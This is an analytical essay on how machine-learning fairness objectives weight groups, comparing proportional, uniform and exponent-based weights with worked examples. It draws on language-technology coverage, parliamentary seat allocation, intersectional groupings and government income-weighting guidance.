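Mongin also examines what happens if observers may choose their own probabilities. Each observer then arrives at a weighted sum, but the weights can differ between observers. This allows uniform group weights but gives no reason to prefer them. In a related argument about how to distribute benefits, *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* rejects the equal-chance assumption as untenable. If that is right, Harsanyi's case for proportional weights is weaker than he thought, but this does not support uniform weights.

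Harsanyi himself would probably have objected to uniform weights. In a 1975 paper, he criticized John Rawls's proposal to judge a society by its worst-off member, arguing that it amounts to assuming a probability near 1 of being that person and that nothing could justify so high a figure. Using uniform weights amounts to assuming a probability of 0.5 of being in B when B's share is 0.1. This is a much smaller exaggeration, but it is open to the same kind of objection.

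### Groups as units

A better defence of uniform weights starts from the idea that some things belong to a group as a whole. Languages are the clearest case. A language with 5,000 speakers is as much a language as one with 500 million, and nobody can keep one alive alone. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) points out that the United Nations declaration on the rights of indigenous peoples recognises a right to revitalise, use, develop and pass on their languages. If small communities have that right as communities, giving each person's errors the same weight could permanently make them the lowest priority.

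Political communities are another case. In *Power Compromise*, Pukelsheim and Grimmett (2024) propose a way to divide the seats of the European Parliament among member states, intended to represent both individual citizens and the citizenry of each state as a whole. On this view, a small state has a standing that doesn't depend on its population.

The obvious reply is that most errors in machine learning fall on individuals. If a bank wrongly turns down a member of A, that person loses a loan, and the loss is no smaller because A has 899 other members. A and B may also be only categories on a form, with no institutions or shared projects, and the form's designer could have drawn the line elsewhere. Harsanyi could add that people's attachment to their language is already part of their utility, so counting persons doesn't leave it out.

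That last point doesn't fully answer the case for languages, because the people with the most to lose may be descendants who would have spoken the language, and they aren't counted. Even so, the argument for protecting a language doesn't specifically support uniform weights. A minimum standard for every language might protect small communities better, since a weight only increases the penalty for errors and doesn't guarantee any level of quality. The case for treating groups as units therefore seems strong when the stakes are collective, such as whether a language gets a usable translation system at all. It is weak for loans and diagnoses, where a developer who wants to favour the minority needs another reason.

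### Swapping groups and swapping people

Another kind of equality is indifference to who bears the errors. Williamson and Menon list seven axioms for an acceptable aggregator. One of them, law invariance, requires an aggregator to give two lists of group risks the same total if they contain the same risks with the same probabilities, where a group's probability is its weight. They take this to mean that the identity of the groups doesn't matter, and call the property clearly desirable.

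Whether the axiom makes identity irrelevant depends on the weights. Model 1 has risks of 0.10 in group A and 0.30 in group B, and its mirror image has 0.30 in A and 0.10 in B. With uniform weights, both models have the same risk distribution, 0.10 with probability 0.5 and 0.30 with probability 0.5, so every law-invariant aggregator must give them the same total.

With proportional weights, the risk of 0.30 has a probability of 0.1 for model 1 and 0.9 for its mirror image. The distributions differ, so law invariance does not require the two models to receive the same value, and the weighted average rises from 0.12 to 0.28. Some law-invariant aggregators still ignore the labels. For example, the largest group risk, which worst-group training minimises, is 0.30 in both cases. But law invariance guarantees indifference to every swap of labels only under uniform weights. Under unequal weights,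 it guarantees indifference only to swaps between groups with the same weight.

The axiom also doesn't rule out favouritism. With weights of 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B, the weighted average is 0.28 for model 1 and 0.12 for the mirror image, so the result depends heavily on which group has the higher risk. The weighted average still satisfies law invariance, because those same weights define the distribution. A developer could therefore choose weights that strongly favour one group and truthfully say that the aggregator is law-invariant.

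Proportional weights have a matching property for individuals, in that the total does not depend on which person suffers an error. Suppose Model 1 classified one more member of B correctly and one more member of A wrongly. It would then make 91 errors in A and 29 in B. The proportional total would stay at 0.120, since 120 people would still get a wrong result, but the uniform total would fall from 0.200 to about 0.196. Under uniform weights, the total does not depend on which group has which error rate. No set of weights has both properties when the groups differ in size.

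People can also use uniform weights without deliberately choosing them. Williamson and Menon's general training objective weights each group by its actual probability, but their version for a finite sample with n groups gives every group a weight of 1/n. On data with 900 people in A and 100 in B, a programmer who copied the sample formula would train with uniform weights, while one who used the general formula would train with proportional weights.

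### Weights in between

A developer who finds nine to one excessive and one to one too little can choose something in between. One common method makes each group's weight proportional to its size raised to a power:

ν_s proportional to n_s^τ

Here n_s is the number of people in group s, and the exponent τ sets how much group size affects the weights. For τ = 0.5, the square roots of 900 and 100 are 30 and 10, so the weights are 30/40 and 10/40.

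| τ | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight per person in A | Weight per person in B | Errors in A that equal one in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 5 | 9 |
| −1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 9 | 81 |

The last column is the ratio of the groups' sizes, raised to the power 1 − τ. At τ = 0.5, three errors in A count as much as one in B. Switching to model 2 exchanges errors at exactly that rate, so the two models tie. A negative τ gives the smaller group the larger weight, and τ = −1 reproduces the "inverse" weights of 0.1 and 0.9.

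The formula doesn't determine which τ is right. The square root (τ = 0.5) is popular partly because it is halfway between the extremes, but it gives equal weight to neither persons nor groups. An average of the proportional and uniform weights, which gives 0.7 and 0.3 here, is easier to interpret, since half of the weight is split equally among people and half equally among groups. It also guarantees every group a minimum weight, however small the group is, whereas under the square root a group's weight shrinks towards zero as its membership does.

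Parliaments that over-represent small states face the same choice. The European Parliament's *How are MEPs elected?* reports that the chamber has had 720 seats since the 2024 elections, with 96 for Germany and six each for states such as Malta. The Official Journal of the European Union (2023) sets out the rule behind this, degressive proportionality, which requires members from more populous states to represent more citizens each. Germany has about 150 times Malta's population but 16 times its seats, roughly the ratio that would result if seats were proportional to population raised to the power 0.55. Each German seat therefore represents between nine and ten times as many people as a Maltese one.

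The rule leaves the exact curve open. The European Parliament's *A permanent system for seat allocation in the EP* (2024), a briefing for one of its committees, proposes seats in proportion to the square root of population, with at least six for every state. It also proposes EU-wide party lists, meant to restore equality among voters. The proposal tries to be fair to both states and persons through separate parts of one system, which a single set of weights can't do.

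### Which languages come first

Research on language technology has used the exponent most explicitly. In *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021) asked how well tools such as machine translation serve speakers of the world's roughly 6,500 languages. They defined a tool's utility in a language as its performance there divided by the best possible performance or, where no maximum is known, by the best performance in any language. They then averaged the utilities, weighting each language by its number of speakers raised to the power τ. The average is 0 if the technology benefits nobody and 1 if it is perfect in every language.

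They call τ = 1 the demographic view and τ = 0 the linguistic one. Most of the tasks they examined scored much better on the demographic view, because developers have concentrated on languages with many speakers. Established tests of question answering covered only 17 languages. If languages without results count as zero, even perfect scores in all 17 would give less than 0.003 on the linguistic view. Speech synthesis reached more than 630 languages, about a tenth of the total, but its quality for most of them was about half that of the best English system.

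The same average can rank languages by how much the world would gain from improving each one. The possible gain from a language is its weight multiplied by the gap between its utility and 1. In an invented example, one language has 900 million speakers and a utility of 0.9, and another has 9 million speakers and a utility of 0.2. At τ = 1 the large language has 100 times the weight of the small one, so raising its utility to 1 would add about 12 times as much to the average as doing the same for the small one. At τ = 0 the small language would add eight times as much as the large one. The order switches at a τ of about 0.45.

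Blasi and colleagues found shifts of this kind in their data:

| Emphasis | Languages that come to the front |
|---|---|
| speakers (τ near 1) | Mandarin Chinese, Hindi, Spanish |
| a balance of both | Amharic, Bambara, Bengali, Thai, Yoruba, Kurdish, Urdu, Oromo |
| languages (τ near 0) | Aimele, Itelmen, North Sami, Warlpiri |

The middle row is perhaps the most useful. Existing tools already serve Mandarin and Spanish fairly well, and Itelmen has very few speakers. A language such as Amharic or Oromo has many speakers and poor tools, so it ranks high under a wide range of τ values. A funder who can't settle on one value could look for languages that rank high under several.

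Unlike the weights in a single trained model, these weights guide how to divide money, data and researchers' time. Two languages can each have their own translation system, so improving one needn't make the other worse, but both draw on the same limited resources.

Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, used the same score to study 22 official languages of India plus English. They chose τ = 1 because they wanted to measure the benefit to every speaker. Their speaker counts run from 1.6 million for Bodo to 691.6 million for Hindi, and weights based on them vary enormously:

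| τ | Hindi's weight | Bodo's weight | Weight of a Bodo speaker relative to a Hindi speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 0.9% | 21 |
| 0 | 4.3% | 4.3% | 432 |

At τ = 0, one Bodo speaker counts as much as 432 Hindi speakers, a much larger ratio than the nine in the population of A and B. Even τ = 1 doesn't quite count every person equally here, because the figures add up first-, second- and third-language speakers, so someone who speaks three of the languages counts three times.

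Khanuja and colleagues accounted for gaps between languages by adding a separate measure, the Gini coefficient, rather than by lowering τ. Economists use this coefficient to measure income inequality. It is 0 when performance is the same in every language and approaches 1 when a system works in only one. Each language counts once, whatever its size. Only relative performance matters, so halving performance in every language would leave the coefficient unchanged. A system that performed equally badly in every language would get a perfect Gini score, so the measure makes sense only alongside one that rewards quality.

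They used both measures to divide a data-labelling budget among languages. At each step, their method gives the next labelled example to the language where it would most improve the weighted score and the Gini coefficient combined, counting both equally. This keeps equal weight per person and equal performance per language as separate aims, which seems clearer than combining them in one exponent, though somebody still has to decide how much each aim matters.

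### Language coverage in 2026

Occhini and colleagues show that actual development is far from any of these schemes. They examined AI resources for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and datasets, using snapshots from each December from 2020 to 2025. The gap between languages widened over that period. English gained up to 50,000 new models in a year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four a year on average. The Gini coefficient for the number of models per language was 0.910, and it rose to 0.966 when they left out multilingual models, which may list hundreds of languages and serve many of them badly.

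They also found that, among languages with at least one model, the number of models rose roughly as the number of speakers to the power 0.31, so a language with 100 times as many speakers had only about four times as many models. If we read that exponent as a value of τ, developers seem to favour small languages even more than a square-root rule would.

That reading would be a mistake, because the fit leaves out the 2,171 languages that have no models, and the number of speakers accounts for only about 30% of the variation among the rest (on a logarithmic scale). Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and 10 models, and Chittagonian has about 13 million speakers and one model. The small languages with many models are mostly European ones supported by governments and institutions, and Latin and Ancient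 Greek have more models than many living languages. Microsoft released a translation system for Klingon, a language invented for television, before it had one for Somali, Cantonese or Igbo. An exponent below 1 can therefore come from a deliberate effort to protect small groups or from an uneven spread of money and prestige, and we can't tell which from the exponent alone.

Blasi and colleagues had already found signs of this in academic research, where the combined economic output of a language's users predicted the number of papers about it better than the number of users did. The weights that developers apply in practice, by choosing what to work on, seem closer to weighting languages by wealth than to weighting them by number of users or equally.

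Counts of models measure effort but not how well the models work. Occhini and colleagues checked their results against published benchmarks and found a similar concentration. They propose ranking languages by readiness, an index of 29 features that include internet infrastructure, economic conditions and existing AI resources. The index is meant to identify communities that could build language technology soon but haven't had the chance. Such a ranking may direct money to where it achieves most in the short run, but a community with poor infrastructure would score low for the same reasons that it lacks language technology now.

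### Smoothed sampling in multilingual training

When a single model is trained on many languages, the exponent does affect that model. Developers have far more text in English than in most other languages. If they drew training text at random from all of it, they would rarely draw from the smaller languages. So they often sample each language in proportion to its amount of text raised to a power below 1, a method known as smoothed or temperature-based sampling. Google's multilingual BERT (2018) used an exponent of 0.7, and Facebook's XLM-R (2019) used 0.3.

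Suppose English has 1,000 times as much text as some other language. Without smoothing, training draws English 1,000 times as often. An exponent of 0.7 reduces this to about 126 times, and an exponent of 0.3 to about 8. On average, smoothing has the same effect as changing the group weights, treating each language as a group.

But the sizes in this formula are amounts of text, and a language's share of the available text can be very different from its share of speakers. An exponent of 1 therefore gives equal weight to every piece of text, not to every speaker. A language with many speakers and little writing online would still get little weight. Lowering the exponent helps such a language, but it gives the same help to a language with equally little text and few speakers. To give every speaker the same weight, a developer would have to replace the amounts of text with counts of speakers.

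Using the same number of examples for every target language may work best for fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a model to a particular task. Khanuja and colleagues cite a study by Debnath and colleagues in which this gave the best performance. The finding is about how models learn, so it would be useful even to someone who thought every speaker should count the same.

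## How the division into groups changes the weights

Uniform weights depend on how many groups somebody has drawn. Imagine that group A, with 900 of the 1,000 people, includes a community of 100 who speak another language at home. A developer could leave this community in A, make it a separate group, or combine it with B under the heading "minorities". Call the community A2 and the other 800 members A1. Uniform weights then come out as follows:

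| Groups | Weight on A1 | Weight on A2 | Weight on B | Weight per person in A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 with A2; B | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| A1; A2; B | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| A1; A2 with B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

If three groups make up 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 of the population, uniform weighting gives the two small groups two thirds of the total weight when they are separate, but half when the developer merges them. Proportional weighting gives them a combined weight of 0.2 in both cases.

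The trained model changes too. In the one-number model, θ is ten times B's weight as long as A1 and A2 have the same best value. The three divisions therefore give θ = 5, 3.3 and 2.5, and B's excess risk rises from 25 to 44 to 56. Under proportional weights, neither θ nor B's excess risk changes.

Uniform weights can even leave a minority worse off than proportional ones. If the developer divides A into ten regions of 90 people each and keeps B whole, B is one of 11 groups and gets a weight of 1/11, or about 0.09, which is slightly less than its population share.

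### Splitting a group without changing the total

Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, uses this dependence to defend weighting groups by size. He grants that weights may seem "antithetical to fairness". But if they represent group sizes, one can split a group into subgroups with equal risk, divide its weight among them, and leave the total unchanged. Take model 1, and let A1 and A2 both have A's risk of 0.10. The proportional total is

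0.8 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.12

as it was before the split. The uniform total falls from 0.20 to about 0.167, though the model makes exactly the same errors.

This is a strong argument against recomputing uniform weights after every split, but a weaker one for proportional weights, because other weights can pass the same test. Someone who starts with weights of 0.5 on A and 0.5 on B can divide A's weight into 0.44 for A1 and 0.06 for A2, and the total stays at 0.20. But this treats the division into A and B as the original one, which needs a reason.

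Proportional weights are the only weights based purely on size that don't depend on the original division into groups. If we split the groups until each of the 1,000 people is a group of one, the groups are all the same size, so each gets a weight of 1/1,000. Adding these weights within the original groups gives the proportional weights, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B.

Cousins's condition of equal risk matters because he also considers power means, aggregators that can count high risks more heavily than a plain average does. With these, splitting a group can raise the total because a subgroup's high risk is no longer averaged with the lower risk of the rest. Williamson and Menon require a convex aggregator partly to rule out the opposite case, in which splitting lowers the total. But the total can still fall if the weights also change. For example, the uniform average is convex, and its total fell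 from 0.20 to 0.167.

A similar difficulty arises when the aim is equal error rates. Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, studied systems that reconstruct a sharp photograph from a blurred one and sometimes change the person's apparent race. One standard of fairness is that the system should preserve people's group equally often for every group. Suppose it does so for 70% of South Asian, East Asian and White people, and reconstructs another 10% of each Asian group as the other. If we count Asians as one group, their rate is 80%, compared with 70% for White people, so the system fails the standard. Jalal and colleagues prove that no system can meet the standard under both groupings unless it can always tell South Asians and East Asians apart.

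A proportional standard, under which each group's share of the outputs matches its share of the inputs, doesn't have this problem. A system can meet it for every grouping at once by choosing at random among the images that could have produced the blur, in proportion to how probable each one is. But this doesn't make the error rates equal. In a collection of 80% dogs and 20% cats, the method turns as many cats into dogs as dogs into cats, so the error rate for cats is four times the rate for dogs.

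### Intersections of several features

Coarse groups avoid some of these choices, but they can hide serious failures. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that accepts Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it accepts half of all men, half of all women, half of all Black people and half of all white people. Suppose every acceptance is correct and every rejection is an error. Each of those four broad groups then has a risk of 0.5, so any weighted average of their risks is also 0.5, and no choice of weights would reveal that the model is wrong about every Black woman and every white man.

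To detect this, a developer has to treat each combination of features, or cell, as a group and choose weights for the cells. For several sensitive features, Williamson and Menon suggest weighting each feature separately and multiplying the weights. The developer could also weight the cells uniformly or by their observed shares of the population. In the example below, 800 of the 1,000 people live in cities and 200 in the countryside, and most of B is rural. The weight per person is in brackets.

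| Cell | People | Uniform over cells | Product of separate shares | Observed joint shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, city | 780 | 0.25 (0.32) | 0.72 (0.92) | 0.78 (1) |
| A, rural | 120 | 0.25 (2.1) | 0.18 (1.5) | 0.12 (1) |
| B, city | 20 | 0.25 (12.5) | 0.08 (4) | 0.02 (1) |
| B, rural | 80 | 0.25 (3.1) | 0.02 (0.25) | 0.08 (1) |

The product column is the surprising one. It uses proportional weights for each feature, 0.9 and 0.1 for the groups and 0.8 and 0.2 for city and countryside. Yet a rural member of B counts for only a quarter of the average person, and a member of B in a city counts for four times the average. The product matches the observed shares only when the features are statistically independent, and here they clearly aren't. It can also put weight on an empty cell, which has no risk to multiply. (If the separate weights are uniform, the product is simply uniform over the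 cells.)

Independence also determines whether a developer can skip the cells and examine one feature at a time. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, measure unfairness by the ratio between groups' rates of receiving a given prediction. They prove that the worst ratio between cells can be calculated from the features separately if those features are independent both in the whole population and among people who receive the same prediction. They acknowledge that real data almost never meet these conditions, so they combine some features into joint cells, based on how strongly the features depend on one another, and treat the rest separately.

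The number of cells grows quickly as features are added. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 cells, more than there are people in the example, and Molina and Loiseau put the typical number of protected features at 10 to 20. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) lists six religions, seven races, 20 countries of origin and three sexual orientations, which multiply to 2,520 cells, and raises the question of how to decide where to stop. With uniform weights over these cells, each country of origin gets 5% of the weight, including the one where most of the population was born. A cell with two people gets as much weight as a cell with hundreds, so the trained model may depend heavily on which two people happened to be in the sample.

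### Age, income and place

Some features, such as age, have no natural groups. A developer can divide people at age 25, but the choice of cut-off affects who gets protection. *Fair Forests* (2017) compares decision trees that protect this single division with trees that protect age as a number. The single cut-off left room for discrimination in nearby ranges, such as 21 to 24 and 26 to 30. Protecting age as a number gave fairer results at every cut-off, including 25.

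The same issue arises when the groups are areas on a map. Geographers call it the modifiable areal unit problem. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) gives an example in which 28 of 52 people (54%) get a negative decision, but in one area 90% do. A boundary around that area makes the disparity obvious, while boundaries that cut through it can make the disparity look smaller by mixing in results from neighbouring areas.

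One could try to avoid cut-offs by making the groups as small as possible. Williamson and Menon extend group weights to income by replacing the sum over groups with an integral over income levels. In a sample where no two people have the same income, each person becomes a group of one. Uniform weights are then the same as proportional weights, and B's 100 members get a total weight of 0.1. The objective also depends only on individual losses and no longer on income. Williamson and Menon mention estimating a smooth income distribution from the sample as an alternative.

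Spreading the weight evenly along the income scale would avoid that collapse, but the weights depend on the scale. If incomes run from 10,000 to 100,000, people below 20,000 get 11% of the weight on a linear scale and 30% on a logarithmic one. Both weightings are uniform, and I can't see what would make either the right one.

Comparing the best-off and worst-off groups is no easier with a continuous feature. Molina and Loiseau point out that their worst-case ratio becomes infinite even for features that follow a simple bell curve. They propose instead measuring how often the disparity between randomly chosen people exceeds a tolerable level. This measure is finite, but common groups affect it more than rare ones.

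### When every possible group counts

In *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy*, Khani, Raghunathan and Liang (2019) examined protecting every group anyone could define, which may seem safest if any fixed list of groups is open to challenge. For each group, they multiply the gap between its average loss and the population's by a weight for that group, then report the largest result. These weights multiply gaps and needn't sum to 1, so they aren't group weights in the earlier sense, but they raise the same question of how much a small group should count.

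Khani and colleagues prove that if all groups have the same weight, no method can reliably estimate the largest gap from a sample. The proof starts with a population whose largest gap is below 0.5 and adds a tiny fraction of new people, half with a loss of 0 and half with a loss of 1. The average loss is between 0 and 1, so at least one of these two new groups is at least 0.5 away from it. If one person in a million is new, a sample of 10,000 people has a 99% chance of containing none of them. The sample then looks the same as one from the original population, although the largest gap is different.

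One solution is to set a group's weight to its population share raised to a power k between 0 and 1. The largest weighted gap can then be estimated, and it is quick to compute because, after sorting people by loss, one only has to check groups made up of everyone above or everyone below some point in the list.

A smaller k protects small groups better but needs more data. If the largest weighted gap is 0.1 and k is 1, a group with 90% of the population can have a gap of at most 0.11, while a group with 10% could have a gap of 1, which is no protection. With k = 0.5, the limit for the smaller group is about 0.32. But for an estimate accurate to within 0.1, the sample size in the paper's theorem is 100 times as large at k = 0.5 as at k = 1. In its experiments on four real datasets, training and test results also differed more when k was small.

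At k = 0.5, the largest weighted gap can't exceed the standard deviation of individual losses. A developer can therefore limit this gap without naming any groups, by penalising the variance of the losses. When Khani and colleagues did this, they halved the variance while raising the average loss by 2–3%.

### Does a small group matter less?

Kearns and colleagues also weight gaps by size, but only for groups that fairly simple rules can define from the protected features. Without such a restriction, they observe, one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group of people it gets wrong. One of their definitions concerns acceptance rates and requires, for every group on the list,

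population share × |group's acceptance rate − overall acceptance rate| ≤ γ

where γ (gamma) is a tolerance. With γ = 0.02, a group with 2% of the population can never violate the rule, even if the classifier rejects every member. Kearns and colleagues say openly that the rule allows a developer to ignore small groups, and they justify this by the difficulty of estimating rates from few people.

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that weighting by group size discounts the people who often face the most discrimination. In their example, a classifier accepts 80% of the majority and 10% of the minority. If the minority is half the population, the size-weighted gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate is 0.175. The weighted gap falls to 0.063 if the minority is 10% of the population and to about 0.007 if it is 1%, a 25-fold drop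 even though each group's acceptance rate stays the same. They propose using the ratio of the two groups' acceptance rates instead, which is eight to one whatever the minority's size. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) repeats the objection to size weights.

Size weights also have the odd effect of making the two groups' gaps from the average risk equal in model 1. A's risk is 0.02 below the average of 0.12, and B's is 0.18 above it, but multiplying each gap by the group's share gives 0.018 for both. The weighted gaps are always equal when there are two groups, so the measure can't distinguish a slight advantage for a large majority from a severe disadvantage for a small minority.

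Molina and Loiseau also worry about tiny groups, but they give the best case for tolerating some unfairness to them. A company might have to give up much of its model's accuracy to protect people with a combination of features that almost none of its customers have. If a model treats one person in a thousand badly, compensating that person directly may be better than changing the model for everyone.

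That reason is based on cost, unlike the statistical one. Having little data about a group makes its error rate uncertain, but it doesn't make an error less harmful to the person who suffers it. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) separates uncertainty from harm by testing whether a disparity is larger than chance would explain, with a separate Bayesian test for very small groups. This seems better than multiplying by size, because a developer can report that the evidence about a group is limited without treating the group as unimportant.

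### Who draws the lines

All of these calculations start from labels that somebody assigned. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) discusses an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica took defendants' races from the records of a county sheriff's office, which used five named categories and marked 343 cases as "Other". Uniform weights over the six labels would give "Other" a sixth of the total. Its members may have little in common, though, so a good average for the label could hide bad results for some of them. An analyst who dropped these cases to tidy the data would give them a weight of zero.

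Official categories also change. Benthall and Haynes recount that the United States census counted "mulattos" in 1870 and 1880, added "quadroons" in 1890, and dropped both in 1900. The census restored "mulatto" in 1910 and removed it for good in 1930, when it counted anyone with any known African ancestry as "Negro". People have been able to mark more than one race only since 2000.

For someone who belongs to two groups, the coding rule makes a large difference. Suppose 40 of the 900 people in A also have a parent from B. Uniform weights give each of them:

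| How the data record the 40 people | Weight per person |
|---|---|
| in A only | 0.56 |
| in B only | 3.6 |
| in both A and B | 4.1 |
| as a third group | 8.3 |

Proportional weights give each of them 1 in every row but the third, where counting them in both groups counts them twice.

Asking people to choose their own category doesn't fully settle how to divide them into groups. Jalal and colleagues cite research in which people's self-reported race better predicts how they vote, while the race others see in them is more informative about discrimination. A developer who wants weights that offset discrimination may therefore need information that a self-identification form doesn't collect.

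Benthall and Haynes argue that using racial categories helps to entrench them, but ignoring them allows a model to reproduce existing inequality unnoticed. They suggest using an algorithm to find groups that are segregated in practice, based on where people live, whom they know, and their appearance, class and ancestry, and then applying fairness methods to those groups. The algorithm could detect local divisions that a national census form misses and track them as they change. However, it would require sensitive data about individuals, and somebody would still have to decide how finely it divides people. With uniform weights, that decision would determine how much each person counts, just as the choice of categories on a census form does.

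## Reasons for and against counting one group's errors more

Williamson and Menon devote one sentence to how to favour a group. If someone feels that the people in group 0 are "more important to treat well", that group can have a weight of 0.9 and group 1 a weight of 0.1. (Their wording puts the larger weight on group 1, but their numbers put it on group 0, which is clearly what they meant.) They don't discuss what would justify this feeling, or why the weight should then be 0.9 rather than 0.6.

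If group 0 has 90% of the population, like group A, these weights are proportional. If it has 95%, they favour group 1, whose members each have a weight of 2, compared with about 0.95 for each member of group 0. A weighting favours a group only relative to a baseline, which here is proportional weights because most reasons for favouring a group concern what happens to individual people.

There are four common reasons for raising a group's weight. Errors may do more harm in that group, its members may be worse off in general, they may have suffered an injustice, or the training data may contain too few of them. These reasons lead to weights of different sizes, and they stop applying at different times.

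### Errors that do more harm

Suppose an error costs a member of B twice as much as a member of A, perhaps because people in B have no savings to fall back on when a bank wrongly refuses them a loan. To find the weights, multiply each group's population share by the harm of an error, then rescale so that the results sum to 1:

A: (0.9 × 1) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) = 0.9 / 1.1 ≈ 0.82

B: (0.1 × 2) / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) = 0.2 / 1.1 ≈ 0.18

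| Harm of an error in B, relative to A | Weights on A and B | θ in the one-number model | Better of the two finished models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.10 | 1 | Model 1 |
| 2 | 0.82, 0.18 | 1.8 | Model 1 |
| 3 | 0.75, 0.25 | 2.5 | tie |
| 9 | 0.50, 0.50 | 5 | Model 2 |

Doubling the harm of errors in B has a modest effect in the one-number model, lowering B's excess risk from 81 to about 67. To justify uniform weights on this ground, a developer would have to show that errors are nine times as harmful in B.

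In principle, researchers could estimate the size of the weight here by following people who were wrongly refused and measuring how much the refusal harmed them. The extra weight should shrink as the difference in harm shrinks, and end when an error hurts both groups equally. If the bank introduced a quick appeal that spared members of B most of the harm, that alone could be enough to end the extra weight.

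Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, criticise common fairness measures for counting how many people in each group a system selects or rejects while ignoring how selection or rejection affects them. One of their scenarios shows why the kind of error matters too. People who fail to repay a mortgage face eviction, and approval would leave a third of the protected group worse off. Extra weight on "errors in B" does not distinguish between wrongly refusing these people and wrongly approving them.

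### Should the stakes go in the loss?

One objection is that differences in harm should be reflected in the loss, not in the group weights. Williamson and Menon write that the loss should ideally capture every aspect of the problem except fairness. If every error in B is exactly twice as harmful, both approaches give the same weighted sum, because doubling each loss in B has the same effect as doubling B's weight.

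The two methods give different results when harm varies within a group. Suppose a wrong refusal does 3 units of harm to a member of B and a wrong approval does 1. Of model 1's 30 errors in B, 15 are of each kind, so the average harm per error is 2. Suppose a change to the model then removes six wrong refusals and adds eight wrong approvals. B now has two more errors, so the change counts as worse for B under any group weight, and a higher weight increases the penalty. But the total harm to B falls by 10 units, because the change removes 18 units and adds 8. A loss function that weighted the two kinds of error by their harm would count the change as an improvement.

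Moving the stakes into the loss also changes what it means to treat the groups equally. If an error has a loss of 2 in group B and 1 in group A, the groups' average losses are equal only when the error rate in B is half the rate in A. Williamson and Menon call a model with equal average losses perfectly fair. Equal expected harm may well be the better standard, but a developer should choose it deliberately.

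The objection is right whenever a developer knows how harmful each kind of error is. A group weight is a fallback for developers who have only a rough average of that harm. Weighting errors by both group and kind to account for the same harm would count it twice. B's errors would then count four times as much as A's, and B's weight would be 0.31 instead of 0.18.

### Income weights in government

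Governments have put numbers on a similar problem. Cost-benefit analysis adds up a policy's gains and losses in money, but an extra pound is usually worth more to a poor household than to a rich one. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising proposals, therefore lets analysts weight a group's gains and losses by

(national median income / group's median income)^1.3

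after adjusting incomes for the size and make-up of households. A gain of £100 to a group on half the national median counts as about £246. The same gain to a group on twice the median counts as about £41.

If A's median income is twice B's, this formula makes a pound lost in B count 2.46 times as much as one lost in A. If errors cost everyone the same amount of money, it gives B a weight of 0.21, which is still too low to make model 2 the better choice. Model 2 has the lower total only if A's median income is more than 2.3 times B's, and the formula gives uniform weights only if the ratio is 5.4.

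The exponent measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises, and estimates of it differ. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5 as plausible, and uses 1.0 to compare present with future benefits. If B has half of A's income, these exponents give B a weight of 0.18, 0.21 or 0.24. In this example, the same model has the lower total with all three weights.

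Income weights suit loans better than diagnoses. When HM Treasury discounts future benefits, it uses a lower rate for health and length of life because it reasons that an extra year of life doesn't lose value as people grow richer. By the same reasoning, a missed diagnosis is no less serious for a rich patient. Giving a poor group extra weight in a medical model therefore requires other evidence that errors harm the group more, for example that poor patients are less likely to get a second opinion.

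These weights are current policy in the UK, where HM Treasury last updated the guide on 5 February 2026. Analysts who use them must also show the unweighted figures. A similar rule would be good for machine learning. Developers could report each model's total under both proportional weights and the chosen weights.

The United States has moved in the other direction. In November 2023, its Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on analysing regulations, to add the option of weights based on the marginal utility of income (*Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, 2025). The new version applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024, but the office rescinded it early in 2025 and went back to the 2003 version (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). In 2024, the Food and Drug Administration produced an analysis that, according to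 the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025), was the first with such weights to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

### Priority to the worse off

Income weights rest on the factual claim that a poor person benefits more from an extra pound. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit described a different idea, the priority view, which holds that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off the recipient is. On this view, an error that reduced a person's wellbeing by the same amount in either group would matter more in B if B's members had worse lives.

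Parfit compared this to altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe because of how high they are, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived below them. Similarly, what matters on the priority view is how badly off people are, not the gap between them and others. A penalty on the difference between group risks can favor a model that narrows the gap but is worse for both groups, and the priority view gives no reason to choose such a model.

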